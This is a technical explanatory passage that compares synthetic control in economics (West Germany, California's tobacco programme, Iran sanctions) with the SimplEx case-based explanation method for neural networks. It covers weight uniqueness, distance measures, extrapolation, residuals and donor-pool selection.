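Abadie explains that the best weights are unique if the target lies outside the hull and the cases are in general position, meaning they have no special alignments. The same conditions limit the number of non-zero weights to at most *k*, the number of characteristics, as they did for West Germany. Exactly one point in the hull is nearest to the target, because if two were equally near, the point halfway between them would be nearer still. General position then ensures that only one set of weights produces that point.

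A duplicate is the simplest special alignment. If two corpus patients have identical records, the model gives them identical representations, and we can split their combined weight in any proportion, even for a target outside the hull.

For a case inside the hull, a solution with at most *k* + 1 past cases always exists, but it may not be the only one. In the prostate cancer model, which has fifty latent numbers, the upper limit is 50 past patients for a case outside the hull and 51 for a case inside it, more than anyone would want to read. The five-patient explanations that did well in the SimplEx experiments are approximations, and the theory doesn't guarantee that such short lists will fit.

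Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote and an appendix that their weights may not be unique. In their example, a third case lies halfway between two others, so a target made of 75% case 1 and 25% case 2 can also be made of 50% case 1 and 50% case 3. They prove that the weights are unique for every target in the hull if no case's representation is an affine combination of the others', meaning a weighted sum whose weights add up to one but may be negative. Their cancer experiment used 100 patients, but a corpus can meet this condition only if it has at most one more case than there are latent numbers, which limits it to 51 patients here.

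For a target at the centre of the square, SimplEx would give each patient a weight of 25%, but only because it starts from equal weights and these already fit perfectly. Asking it for only two patients would rule out that answer but give no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

Abadie thinks ties are rarely a problem in studies of a single country, because even a moderate number of characteristics tends to put the country outside the hull. Fifty latent numbers may do the same for a patient. But a unique best answer can fit only slightly better than the next one. Suppose we add a third latent number to the square, with a value of 0.010 for the target, 0.001 for Rosa and Karl, and 0 for Nina and Omar. The target at the centre is now outside the hull, and the unique best answer is half Rosa and half Karl, with a residual of 0.009. Half Nina and half Omar gives a residual of 0.010. A reader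 who sees only the best pair would not know that a completely different pair fits almost as well.

### Preferring cases close to the target

Abadie and Jérémy L'Hour proposed a way to choose among equally good fits. Their penalised estimator picks the weights that minimise

$$\lVert X_1 - X_0W\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} w_j\,\lVert X_1 - X_j\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the squared residual. The sum in the second term is the weighted average squared distance from the target to the individual cases, which also drives interpolation bias. The analyst chooses λ > 0. A tiny λ only breaks ties among exact fits, by selecting the one whose cases are closest to the target. A very large λ puts all the weight on the nearest case.

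Take the earlier example of a target at 5 on a line, with cases at 1, 6 and 7. We can match it exactly by putting 80% on the case at 6 and 20% on the case at 1, which gives a weighted sum of squared distances of 4. We can also match it exactly with two thirds on the case at 7 and one third on the case at 1, which gives a sum of 8. A tiny λ selects the first mix. With λ = 0.2, the case at 6 gets 86% and the average moves to 5.3. Once λ reaches two thirds, the case at 6 gets all the weight and the average is 6, so the fit is worse but the explanation uses only one case.

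*Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) adopts this penalty because ties are typical for targets inside the hull. The penalised answer is unique unless the donors have certain further alignments. The square has one of these, since all four patients lie on a circle around the centre, and so the sum is 1 for every exact fit. If we move Nina and Omar halfway towards the centre, their sum falls to 0.25 and the penalty selects them.

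R-universe's *Penalized Synthetic Control Estimation* documents free software that applies the penalty to a single treated unit and includes a function for choosing λ from the data. Setting λ to exactly zero restores the ordinary method, in which different combinations of cases can fit equally well. The user must also decide in advance how much each characteristic counts.

Adding the penalty to SimplEx is an inference, but it would be easy. If the target lies inside the hull, a tiny λ leaves the reconstructed score practically unchanged, and the doctor sees patients whom the model places near Joe. That helps if the doctor will consider those patients' real outcomes. It would not make Nina and Omar the true reason for the decision, though, because the penalty only selects among equally accurate descriptions. The penalty doesn't guarantee better predictions either, and in the Spanish placebo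 tests, penalising distant regions made predictions worse.

### How the measure of distance changes the answer

Which cases are nearest depends on how much a mismatch in each characteristic counts. In synthetic control, the constants $v_h$ in the fitting formula set this. If the first number in the original square counts four times as much as the second, Rosa and Karl are at a squared distance of 4 from the centre and Nina and Omar are still at 1, so the penalty selects Nina and Omar. If the second number counts four times as much instead, the penalty selects Rosa and Karl. Neither choice affects which mixes are exact, because a mismatch of zero stays zero however heavily it counts.

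When the target lies outside the hull, the constants matter even without a penalty. The earlier triangle is an example, with cases at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) and a target at (3, 3).

| How much the first characteristic counts relative to the second | Nearest point | Weight on (4, 0) | Weight on (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | (2, 2) | 50% | 50% |
| 3 times as much | (2.5, 1.5) | 62.5% | 37.5% |
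| 9 times as much | (2.8, 1.2) | 70% | 30% |

The weight on the case at (4, 0) stays above 25% and below 75%, however large or small we make this ratio.

In *Synthetic Control*, Abadie and Shang (2026) work out which weights are possible in general. The nearest point always lies on a part of the hull's surface that is visible from the target. The sloping side is the only visible side of the triangle, so the case at the origin never gets weight. Abadie and Shang also consider a wider class of distance measures, which can count a mismatch in a combination of characteristics, such as the sum of two. Under these measures, every point on a visible side is the nearest point for some measure, so the weight on (4, 0) can be anything from zero to 100%.

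Standard software uses trial and error to find the constants that best predict outcomes before the event, and it can stop at a solution that isn't the best. It can also set some constants to zero, which makes it ignore the corresponding characteristics. Abadie and Shang instead check each visible part of the hull's surface, which guarantees that they find the best solution. In a study of California's tobacco programme with 38 donor states and seven characteristics, the surface has 26,282 parts, counting corners and edges. Only 3,839 are visible from California, and 226 remain possible if each characteristic has its own constant.

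For California, the exact search gave almost the same weights as the original study. For West Germany, it gave a different list.

| Donor | Earlier study | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 42% | 50.7% |
| United States | 22% | 13.5% |
| Japan | 16% | 14.6% |
| Switzerland | 11% | 16.6% |
| Netherlands | 9% | none |
| Australia | none | 4.5% |

Some of the change may come from the data, because Abadie and Shang used characteristics from the 1970s, while the earlier weights used values from the 1980s. The two versions of synthetic West Germany have almost the same GDP before 1990. Both imply that reunification had a large and growing cost, though the average cost is somewhat smaller with the new weights. With the wider class of distance measures, the donors change again, but the estimated effect remains similar.

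This is reassuring to an economist, who is trying to estimate the effect, but less so to someone explaining a model's decision, because the list of cases is the explanation. If Joe's explanation replaced one patient with another and shifted nine percentage points of weight to a third, a doctor would be reading about different people, even if the score stayed the same.

We also can't tell from the weights on cases how much each characteristic counted. For California, Abadie and Shang compute two distance measures that both lead to the published weights on states. Cigarette sales in 1988 get 22% of the importance in one and 56% in the other. To report a single measure, they recommend using either of the rules that produced these two, but the choice between the rules is a convention.

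### Distance inside a network

SimplEx sets every $v_h$ to one, so its explanations can depend on how the latent numbers are scaled. Suppose we take Joe's model, double the first of its fifty latent numbers for every patient, and halve the coefficient that the last layer multiplies it by. The model's predictions don't change. But a difference in the first latent number now counts four times as much in the squared distance, so SimplEx may select different patients to explain the same prediction.

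We can also replace the latent numbers with combinations of them and adjust the last layer to keep the predictions the same. Each change has the same effect as choosing another distance measure from Abadie and Shang's wider class. Their result implies that, for a target outside the hull, every point on the visible surface is the SimplEx answer for some version of the network with identical predictions. This is an inference, because Abadie and Shang do not discuss neural networks.

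An analyst can remove part of this arbitrariness by dividing each latent number by its spread across the corpus, which is also the simplest choice of $v_h$ in synthetic control. Doubling a latent number for every case then makes no difference. The Mahalanobis distance, which also corrects for correlations among the latent numbers, would give the same answer for all the versions, but nothing shows that this answer is the right one.

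The choice of layer raises the same problem on a larger scale. In the image experiments described earlier, the past images that counted as similar to a blue car changed from layer to layer. SimplEx needs the last hidden layer to rebuild the score, but that doesn't make similarity in that layer the correct measure.

Choosing the distance measure by how well the resulting mix reproduces the model's score could, at the extreme, mean matching the score and ignoring everything else. Any patient who scored higher than Joe, mixed in the right proportion with any patient who scored lower, would then fit perfectly. If 50 patients scored higher and 50 scored lower, there would be 2,500 perfect explanations with two patients each. Abadie and Shang warn economists of a similar problem, where a search that is allowed to ignore characteristics can end up matching a country on just one of them.

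### Close fits by chance

For economists, an exact fit can also be an accident. To show how, Abadie uses a linear factor model, a standard description of how outcomes in many countries move together. Without the event, the outcome of country *j* in year *t* is

$$Y^{N}_{jt} = \delta_t + \theta_t Z_j + f_t\,\mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is a trend that all the countries share, $Z_j$ stands for the characteristics the economist has measured, and $\mu_j$ stands for those nobody has measured. The factors $\theta_t$ and $f_t$ determine how much these characteristics matter in each year, and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is a temporary shock to one country.

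A synthetic control that matched both $Z$ and $\mu$ would give an unbiased estimate. The economist cannot measure $\mu$, but can match the outcomes before the event, which partly depend on it. Engelbrektson explains that if these outcomes match but $\mu$ does not, the shocks must have exactly made up the difference. This is more likely when the shocks are larger and less likely when there are more years to match. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller proved that, if the measured characteristics and the earlier outcomes match exactly, the bias has an upper limit that rises with the ratio of the size of the shocks to the number of years before the event. The limit also rises with the number of donors and the number of unmeasured factors.

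A made-up example shows how quickly the risk changes. Suppose every donor's unmeasured characteristics put its outcome 2 units below the treated country's. Each year, each donor also has a shock of +2 or −2, with equal probability, while the treated country has none. A donor matches the treated country perfectly only if all its shocks before the event are +2. The table gives the probability that at least one donor matches perfectly by luck.

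| Years before the event | 20 donors | 1,000 donors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 62% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 0.1% |

After the event, the lucky donor's shocks average zero again, so its outcome is on average 2 units too low, and the economist mistakes those 2 units for an effect of the event. Mixing several donors makes accidental fits even more likely. The risk is fairly low for West Germany, which has sixteen donors and thirty years of matching GDP.

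The mathematical limit assumes an exact match, so a long series doesn't make a badly fitting synthetic control reliable. Abadie recommends leaving out donors that are clearly unlike the treated unit and adding characteristics that predict the outcome well. Bottmer also warns that with more finely divided data, the donors may greatly outnumber the years before the event, which makes accidental fits and ties more likely. But a large donor pool isn't always harmful. Abadie cites work by Bruno Ferman showing that, under certain conditions, the bias disappears as the numbers of donors and years both grow.

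### What a larger corpus changes

The sources on synthetic control do not cover whether SimplEx overfits when the corpus is large. The comparison below is an inference from the factor model.

There is no such overfitting for the model's own score. The network computes Joe's representation from his record without any random shock, and his score depends only on that representation, so an exact match in latent space gives the correct score whatever the size of the corpus. Adding patients never increases the smallest possible residual, because all the old mixes remain available, but it does increase the number of different lists that fit. A tiny residual from a corpus of 100,000 patients is therefore weak evidence that the patients on the list are special.

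The factor model becomes relevant when a doctor uses the patients' real outcomes to predict Joe's. Some facts that affect survival, such as a second illness, may be missing from the 26 values that the network receives. These facts correspond to $\mu$, and patients who match Joe in latent space can differ from him in all of them. The fifty latent numbers can't serve the same purpose as fifty years of GDP, because each year of GDP is a new observation of the outcome, while the latent numbers are all calculated from one record. Matching Joe on more latent numbers therefore cannot reveal an illness that didn't affect the values in that record.

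The choice of corpus can still let chance affect which patients look similar. If the network has partly memorised its training patients, Bill's representation may reflect the fact that he died, as well as his medical condition. Joe's representation can't reflect his own outcome, because the network wasn't trained on it. The two could then look similar because of an accident in Bill's history, much as a lucky shock makes two countries look alike. Using a corpus of patients the network wasn't trained on would avoid this.

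A larger corpus also has an advantage, because it is more likely to contain patients close to Joe. Ordinary SimplEx does not favor them over a mix of distant patients that fits just as well. With even a small penalty on distance, SimplEx can select patients closer to him from a larger corpus.

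## What if the decision lies outside the range of past cases?

Suppose a corpus has two cases, at 0 and 10 on a single measurement, and the target is at 14. Non-negative weights that sum to one can't produce an average above 10, so the best convex combination puts all the weight on the case at 10 and leaves a residual of 4. If we allow negative weights, weights of −0.4 on the case at 0 and 1.4 on the case at 10 also sum to one and match the target exactly.

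If the case at 0 has an outcome of 20 and the case at 10 has an outcome of 40, the convex combination predicts 40 for the target. The other weights predict 1.4 × 40 − 0.4 × 20 = 48, which is the value at 14 on a straight line through the two cases. That prediction is right if the line continues, but it could be badly wrong if the outcome levels off after 10. We can't tell which from the corpus because it has no cases beyond 10.

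The convex combination ignores the upward trend, but its nonzero residual shows that the target lies beyond the cases. The extrapolating weights use the trend and leave no residual, so the reader can tell that the target is out of range only from the weights, one of which is negative and the other above 1. For a target at 1,000, the weights would be −99 and 100, and the residual would still be zero.

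Extrapolation also magnifies chance errors. If each past outcome includes an independent random error of typical size 1, the convex prediction has an error of the same size, while the extrapolated prediction has an error of about 1.5 for the target at 14 and about 140 for the target at 1,000.

### West Germany by regression

Abadie compares the synthetic control weights for West Germany with the weights that a linear regression implies for the same sixteen countries.

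| Country | Regression | Synthetic control | Country | Regression | Synthetic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.26 | 0.42 | Switzerland | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Japan | 0.19 | 0.16 | France | 0.04 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 0.14 | 0.09 | Norway | 0.04 | 0 |
| United States | 0.13 | 0.22 | Belgium | 0.00 | 0 |
| Australia | 0.12 | 0 | Spain | −0.01 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 0.12 | 0 | Italy | −0.05 | 0 |
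| Denmark | 0.08 | 0 | Portugal | −0.08 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0.06 | 0 | Greece | −0.09 | 0 |

Both sets of weights sum to one. But if Greece's GDP per head had been 1,000 dollars higher in some year after 1990, the regression's estimate of West Germany's GDP per head without reunification would have been 90 dollars lower in that year. There is no obvious economic reason for this.

The regression matches all six of West Germany's characteristics exactly, and it would do so however different the other countries were. Matching six characteristics with weights that sum to one means solving seven equations, and the regression has sixteen weights to solve them with. Unless one characteristic is an exact linear function of the others across the sixteen countries, a solution exists for any target, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the countries are good comparisons.

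West Germany's inflation was unusually low, at 2.6%, and synthetic West Germany only gets down to 3.5%. Negative weights can close almost all of this gap. Suppose we put a weight of −0.05 on a country with 20% inflation and add 0.05 to the weight of a country with 3%, so that the weights still sum to one (both rates are invented). The average falls by 0.85 points to 2.65%, although we have found no country that resembles West Germany any better.

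Synthetic control leaves the mismatch between the treated unit and its composite visible. Abadie suggests this mismatch may matter less if the composite closely tracks the treated unit's outcome during a period not used for fitting.

### When the match stays imperfect

*Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (Spruk, 2026) recounts Bruno Ferman and Cristine Pinto's finding that synthetic control is biased when the fit before the event is imperfect. A longer history does not necessarily help.

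A made-up example shows why. Each country's yearly outcome is its sensitivity to the world economy times the state of the world economy, plus a random shock of typical size 1. Before the event, the world economy is at +1 in half of the years and −1 in the other half. Donor A is as sensitive as the treated country and donor B's sensitivity is higher by 1, so the correct weighting puts 100% on A.

If B gets a weight of *w*, the average squared gap between the treated country and the composite is

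$$w^2 + \big[w^2 + (1-w)^2\big] + 1 .$$

The first term comes from the wrong sensitivity, the bracket from the donors' shocks, and the 1 from the treated country's own shocks. The total is 2 with all the weight on A, but it falls to a minimum of about 1.67 at *w* = 1/3, because mixing two donors partly cancels their shocks. Synthetic control therefore gives a third of the weight to the wrong country, and more data would only make the estimate of that third more precise. If the world economy then rises to +3, the composite is too high by 1 on average, and the economist mistakes this error for an effect of the event.

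A mismatch is easier to repair when a country has a higher outcome than every donor but rises and falls with them. Ferman and Pinto propose subtracting each country's average from before the event, and Abadie mentions using growth rates or yearly changes instead. All these adjustments work only if the level doesn't affect later changes, but it may do so in economic growth, where some theories imply that poorer countries tend to catch up. Taking yearly changes can also add noise, since the difference between two independent shocks of typical size 1 is typically about 1.4.

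### Allowing a limited amount of extrapolation

Economists whose synthetic control fits badly often go back to regression. Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2020), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, propose a compromise. They start from the synthetic control weights $w_i$, estimate how much the remaining mismatch distorts the result, and correct for it:

$$\hat Y_1 = \sum_i w_i Y_i + \Big(\hat m(X_1) - \sum_i w_i\,\hat m(X_i)\Big).$$

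Here $\hat m(X)$ is the outcome that a model fitted to the donors predicts for a unit with characteristics *X*. The bracket is the predicted outcome for the treated unit minus the predicted outcome for its synthetic control. If the treated unit and its synthetic control have exactly the same characteristics and the model is linear, the bracket is zero and the estimate doesn't change.

The recommended model is ridge regression, whose penalty λ flattens its slopes. The corrected estimate is then still a weighted sum of the donors' outcomes, and λ controls how far the new weights can move from the original ones. For the target at 14, lowering λ moves the estimate from the convex answer toward full extrapolation.

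| Penalty λ | Weight on case at 0 | Weight on case at 10 | Residual | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| 150 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 3 | 42 |
| 50 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 2 | 44 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 48 |

Negative weights appear here only when the target lies outside the convex hull. Ordinary ridge regression can assign them even when the target is inside the hull, as it did for Anna and Ben.

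Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to Kansas, which cut income taxes sharply in 2012. Ordinary synthetic control fitted poorly. In 2004 and 2005, synthetic Kansas was two to four percent richer than the real state, while the estimated effect of the tax cuts was only about three percent. The correction improved the fit, and the estimated effect remained negative. The six states that already had weight kept roughly the same weights, and only Louisiana received a sizable negative weight. A reader could therefore still examine the list of states, which would be much harder with ordinary ridge regression because it gave many states negative weights.

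The correction reduces bias but increases variance, and it can also fit the weights to random shocks. In simulations based on data from American states, it removed more than 75% of the bias in two of the four settings and less in the others, and total error fell in all four. But where the original fit was already good, too small a penalty made total error larger than with no correction. Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the penalty, λ, by leaving out one calendar quarter at a time and predicting it from the rest.

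A similar correction should be easy to make for SimplEx, though this is an inference, since the correction was designed for synthetic control. The network's last layer is known, so there is no need to estimate a regression. If the target's raw score is 6 and the best mix of corpus patients gives 4, the explanation can attribute 4 to those patients and report the remaining 2 as something no mix of them accounts for. A doctor can understand "partly like Bill" far more easily than "minus 20% like Max", so reporting the missing 2 seems better than hiding it in negative weights.

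### Can the residual flag an unfamiliar patient?

Crabbé and colleagues tested whether SimplEx's residual could help identify patients from a population not represented in the model's training data. Using their risk model for American prostate cancer patients and a corpus of Americans, they mixed 100 other American patients with 100 British ones and sorted all 200 by residual, largest first. The British patients tended to have larger residuals, so checking patients in that order would find them sooner than checking at random.

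This shows that the residual carries some information about unfamiliarity, but not that the model is wrong about patients with large residuals. Nationality is a rough measure of unfamiliarity, because many British patients resemble American ones and should have small residuals.

The residual can also be small for a record far outside the range of past cases. It measures distance between latent representations, and a network can give very different records similar representations. Suppose a network treats every blood test result above 100 as if it were 100, and no corpus patient had a result above 120. A new patient with a result of 5,000, perhaps because of a typing error, gets the same representation as an otherwise identical patient with 110, and the residual can be zero. An auditor should also check whether the patient's original record lies within the range of the corpus. This limitation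 is an inference from how SimplEx calculates the residual.

An explainer can also check the reconstructed score, which economists can't do, because the explainer knows the number that the weights are supposed to reproduce. A convex combination can't have a higher raw score than the highest-scoring patient in the corpus, so if the target's score is higher still, the shortfall is obvious. But if the score depends only on the first of two latent numbers, a target can be far outside the hull on the second and still have its score reproduced perfectly.

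### Is nearly every new case outside the hull?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that new cases almost never fall inside the convex hull of a dataset with more than about a hundred dimensions. If so, almost every new case would trigger a warning that it lies outside the hull.

A new case can easily fall outside the convex hull of the past cases when each case has many measurements. If we have 100 past cases, a new case from the same population has a 2 in 101 chance of being higher than all of them or lower than all of them on any one measurement. With fifty independent measurements, the chance that this happens on at least one is 63%, and one is enough to put the case outside the hull.

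The true figure is higher, because a case can be within the range on every measurement and still be outside the hull, as (3, 3) was for the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). In a symmetric cloud of points, the exact centre is the position most likely to be inside the hull, and J. G. Wendel proved a theorem in 1962 that gives its chance of being inside. With 100 random points in fifty dimensions, that chance is only 50%. The prostate cancer experiment also had 100 cases in its corpus and fifty dimensions in its latent representation. Real latent numbers are correlated, which makes the problem less severe, but most patients in the experiment were probably outside the hull.

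SimplEx nevertheless reconstructed them well, because a case can be outside the hull and still very close to it. Suppose the past cases are spaced evenly around a circle with a radius of 1. Their hull is a polygon, and a new case on the circle falls outside it unless it coincides with an old one. The residual, which is the distance from the new case to the polygon, is at most 0.05 with ten past cases and 0.0005 with a hundred, so it soon becomes too small to matter.

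In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, and Local Generalization in Common Neural Networks* (2022), Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot replied to the 2021 argument by studying the last hidden layer, the one SimplEx uses. He used a second network to compress that layer's values into fewer dimensions, and most test cases then fell inside the hull of the training cases. He also found that accuracy was more closely related to a case's distance from the training data than to whether it was inside the hull.

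The compression distorts the space, so being inside the hull in the compressed space does not guarantee a small SimplEx residual. Both works also suggest that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to a model's performance. The size of the residual is more useful for an explanation by cases, especially when compared with the residuals of ordinary patients. Abadie similarly asks only that a treated country be close to the hull.

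### Warning signs in the weights

A residual doesn't help when the weights come from a regression that fits everything. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues showed how to extract weights on past dates from a forecasting model. They treat those weights like an investor's portfolio and calculate four measures.

- **Concentration** is the share of the total weight, ignoring signs, that belongs to the largest few weights. They use the top 5%.
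- **Short position** is the sum of the negative weights. The name comes from short selling, where an investor profits if a price falls.
- **Leverage** is the sum of all the weights. Above one, the model amplifies past outcomes, and between zero and one it dilutes them.
- **Turnover** is how much the weights change from one forecast to the next, added up over all past dates and all forecasts.

Suppose a model gives five past quarters the weights 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.1. The weights sum to a leverage of 1.2, and the negative ones sum to a short position of −0.3. The absolute values sum to 1.8, so the largest weight makes up half of that total. If the first weight drops to 0.7 in the next forecast, the last rises to 0.1 and the others stay the same, the turnover is 0.4.

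Leverage can become large when current conditions are more extreme than anything in the data. In a regression through zero with one past case at 1 and a target at 3, the past case gets a weight of 3. This weight reflects both that the target is in the same direction as the past case and that it is three times as far from zero. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest dividing the weight by the size of the target when comparing similarity across dates.

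Some of these measures are uninformative for some models. A random forest always has a short position of zero and a leverage of one, however strange the target is. It can't predict an outcome above the highest in its data, so it behaves like the convex combination that stopped at 10, but it doesn't produce a residual. SimplEx weights have the same short position and leverage, so SimplEx users need the residual.

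### Inflation after the first lockdown

The third quarter of 2020 was a hard test for forecasting models. The previous quarter contained the first Covid lockdowns, and nothing like it was in the data, which ran from 1961 to 2019. US inflation was 4.5% in the third quarter. All the models that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues examined forecast less, and some forecast about −5%.

| Model | Concentration | Leverage | Short position | Turnover, 2020 to early 2024 |
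|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0 | 13 |
| Random forest | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |
| Neural network | 0.35 | 3.18 | −0.13 | 16 |
| Neural network with economic theory | 0.18 | 0.43 | −2.41 | 27 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.22 | 0.99 | −2.42 | 90 |
| Ridge regression | 0.16 | 1.00 | −5.27 | 98 |
| Regression on a few summary factors | 0.16 | 1.00 | −18.78 | 265 |

Much of the error came from the heavy weight the models gave to the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, particularly the last quarter of 2008. Oil prices and economic activity had also collapsed in that quarter, and inflation had fallen steeply. The standard neural network put more than 20% on the first quarter of 2009 and almost 10% on the last quarter of 2001. Its weights added up to more than three, so it amplified the effect of those quarters on its prediction.

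Ridge regression and the network with economic theory made a different mistake. They treated early 2020 as the opposite of the late 1970s, when inflation was very high, and gave those years negative weights. If average inflation is 3.6%, a hypothetical quarter with 12% inflation and a weight of −0.1 lowers the forecast by 0.84 points more than an average quarter with the same weight would. Many such quarters can push a forecast below zero. According to Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, an analyst who removed these implausible contributions would have raised both forecasts above zero.

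This explains the models very well. It shows how they arrived at a bad forecast, including their negative weights on the 1970s. A convex explanation has no negative weights, so it could show which past quarters 2020 resembled, but not that a model used some quarters as opposites. Extrapolating weights therefore have a real advantage when the model itself extrapolates.

Using the weights to correct a forecast is harder, and implausible comparisons are easier to spot once we know the outcome. For the second quarter of 2020, boosted trees also relied on a comparison with the financial crisis, and their low forecast was very accurate. One quarter later, the same comparison made every model's forecast inaccurate.

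Negative weights have a mixed record too. The regression on summary factors was one of only two models that forecast a clear fall in GDP for the end of 2008, partly because it gave negative weights to earlier expansions, treating current conditions as their opposite. A year later, during the recovery, it gave negative weights to the recessions of the early 1980s, which helped raise its growth forecast from around 3% to more than 6%. That forecast was too high.

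A leverage of one doesn't mean a forecast is reliable either. Ridge regression had a leverage of 1.00 in the third quarter of 2020, but only because positive weights of about 6.3 offset negative weights of about −5.3. Low concentration can also be a bad sign. For the first quarter of 2021, most models spread their weight fairly evenly over sixty years because they failed to identify which past periods were relevant, and they forecast about 3.6%, the long-run average. An analyst can use these measures to decide what to check, but not to determine whether a forecast is wrong.

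### When the past hides a difference

A target can match the past cases closely for years and still be outside their range in a way that matters only later. Spruk studies this problem in estimates of what sanctions cost Iran. In 2012, the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the international payments network. Two years later, the world oil price fell by more than half. Iran depends heavily on oil, so the lower price would have hurt it even without sanctions.

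Before 2012, the oil price rose along with incomes in most developing economies. A country could therefore follow Iran's path for either of two reasons, because it depended on oil or because it was growing quickly anyway. Suppose a country's income changes each year by

$$a \times \text{growth} + b \times \text{oil},$$

where "growth" is the general trend and "oil" is the change in the oil price. Let Iran have *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and another country *a* = 3 and *b* = 0. In years when growth and oil both rise by 1, both countries gain 3, so the match is perfect. If growth then rises by 1 while oil falls by 2, Iran loses 3 and the other country gains 3. Synthetic control would blame the gap of 6 on the sanctions.

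Spruk calls the oil price a silent factor because the outcomes before the event show almost nothing about how strongly each country depends on it. More years of the same kind would not help, since growth and the oil price would keep moving together.

The actual synthetic Iran consists of Mexico (37%), Nigeria (25%), Thailand (24%) and Kazakhstan (13%). It follows Iran's income before 2012 with a typical error of about 1.4%. But oil rents, roughly the profits from oil production, made up 22.9% of Iran's GDP and only 7.3% of synthetic Iran's. Iran lies well outside the hull on this one characteristic, because Kazakhstan had the highest share of any donor, at 16.6%, and even giving it all the weight would leave synthetic Iran 6.3 percentage points short.

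Adding oil rents to the characteristics to match barely helped, and the gap in oil rents was still more than 13 points. The usual software gave oil rents a weight of almost zero because matching on them did not improve the fit to incomes before 2012.

Ordinary synthetic control implies that sanctions made Iran 12% poorer from 2012 to 2015 and 8% poorer afterwards. The first estimate holds up under every adjustment for oil that Spruk tries, but the second does not. In 2016 and 2017, each extra point of oil rents was associated with about 0.5% less income. Multiplied by the gap of about 15.5 points, that comes to nearly 8%, enough to account for the whole later loss. For 2018 to 2024, the adjustment turns the loss into a gain. Spruk does not believe the gain either, because growth in the donor countries had also departed from its earlier patterns by then. Spruk concludes that the long-run effect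 can't be identified from the data.

The adjustment is a form of augmented synthetic control. It runs a regression across countries to estimate how income changed with dependence on oil, controlling for each country's earlier growth, and uses the result to correct the remaining gap. The regression includes Azerbaijan and Angola, which depend on oil even more than Iran. They get no weight in synthetic Iran, but including them lets the regression reach Iran's level of dependence without extrapolating.

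In simulations based on this case, where the true long-run effect was −5%, ordinary synthetic control was off by about 16 percentage points on average, and the adjusted version was off by less than one. When oil had no effect on outcomes, the adjustment roughly doubled the typical error. It also couldn't remove the bias when the treated country was sensitive to a second shock in a way that its oil rents didn't reflect.

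Researchers can detect the danger before they look at the treated country's later outcomes. Spruk uses the donors to predict the oil price from the general pattern of growth, then divides the gap between the actual and predicted price by the typical gap before 2012. The ratio was below 2 in every year up to 2011 and between 6 and 11 from 2015. This check only works for a shock that someone has thought of and can measure.

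A new shock can't affect SimplEx's reconstruction of the model's score, because the trained model stays the same, but it can make a doctor's prediction wrong if it is based on the outcomes of Joe's matches. Suppose lung disease made no difference to survival among the patients in the training data. Nothing in training would then have led the network to represent it, just as nothing led the software to count oil rents. The residual can therefore be close to zero even if Joe has lung disease and Bill and Max don't.

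If a dangerous respiratory virus starts to circulate, Bill's and Max's records become a poor guide to Joe's prospects. The doctor could find the problem by comparing Joe's lung function with the weighted average for Bill and Max, as Spruk does with oil rents. Applying the check to patients is an inference, and it works only if the doctor suspects that lung function matters and has a record of it.

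## How does the choice of cases bias the explanation?

SimplEx can give weight only to patients in the corpus. If a hospital leaves out every patient the model was wrong about, the explanation for Joe will contain only patients the model was right about, however unreliable it is for people like him. Economists have a similar problem with the donor pool and have developed rules about which units to leave out.

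### Rules for a donor pool

Abadie advises leaving out any unit that went through a similar event, because its outcomes no longer show what happens without one. For example, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller studied a tobacco programme that California's voters approved in 1988, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for a media campaign. They dropped four states that started their own tobacco programmes, seven that raised the tax by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia, which left 38 states as donors (McClelland and Gault, *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy*, 2017).

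They estimated that by 2000 the programme had cut yearly sales by 26 packs per person. Suppose they had kept a state whose own programme cut sales by 20 packs, and it had received a quarter of the weight. Synthetic California's sales would have been 5 packs lower, and the estimated effect would have shrunk to 21 packs.

California raised its tax by another 50 cents in 1999, an increase that would have disqualified a donor state. The estimate for 2000 therefore mixes the effects of two policies, and McClelland and Gault argue that the study should have ended earlier.

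A similar problem arises when the event indirectly affects a donor. If Californians had driven to Nevada for cheaper cigarettes, sales there would have risen, and a synthetic California that included Nevada would have made the programme look more effective than it was.

Abadie also advises dropping a unit that had a large shock of its own, but only if the same shock would not have hit the treated unit without the treatment. A donor country with a banking crisis in the 1990s would make synthetic West Germany too poor. But if the crisis would have reached West Germany even without reunification, dropping that country could make synthetic West Germany too rich.

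The donor pool should also exclude units very different from the treated one, to limit interpolation bias. This rule is the hardest to apply. In *Splash! Robustifying Donor Pools for Policy Studies*, Greathouse, Bayani and Coupet (2023) imagine a school with a new mathematics curriculum. An analyst might compare it only with schools in communities with a median income above $70,000, but it is hard to justify that limit over $80,000, or to decide whether to include schools in neighbouring states.

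Ferguson and Ross (2021), in *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*, make the same point about California. California is closer to Germany or the United Kingdom than to Nebraska or Utah in population and GDP, but its attitudes to smoking may be closer to those of other American states. They know of no agreed criteria for settling such questions.

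### When the best comparison is also affected

The rules can conflict because a country's neighbours are often both the most similar donors and the ones an event is most likely to affect. Austria has 42% of the weight in synthetic West Germany, and reunification may well have hurt Austria's economy. Di Stefano and Mellace (2026), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, report that leaving Austria out more than doubles the error of the fit before reunification.

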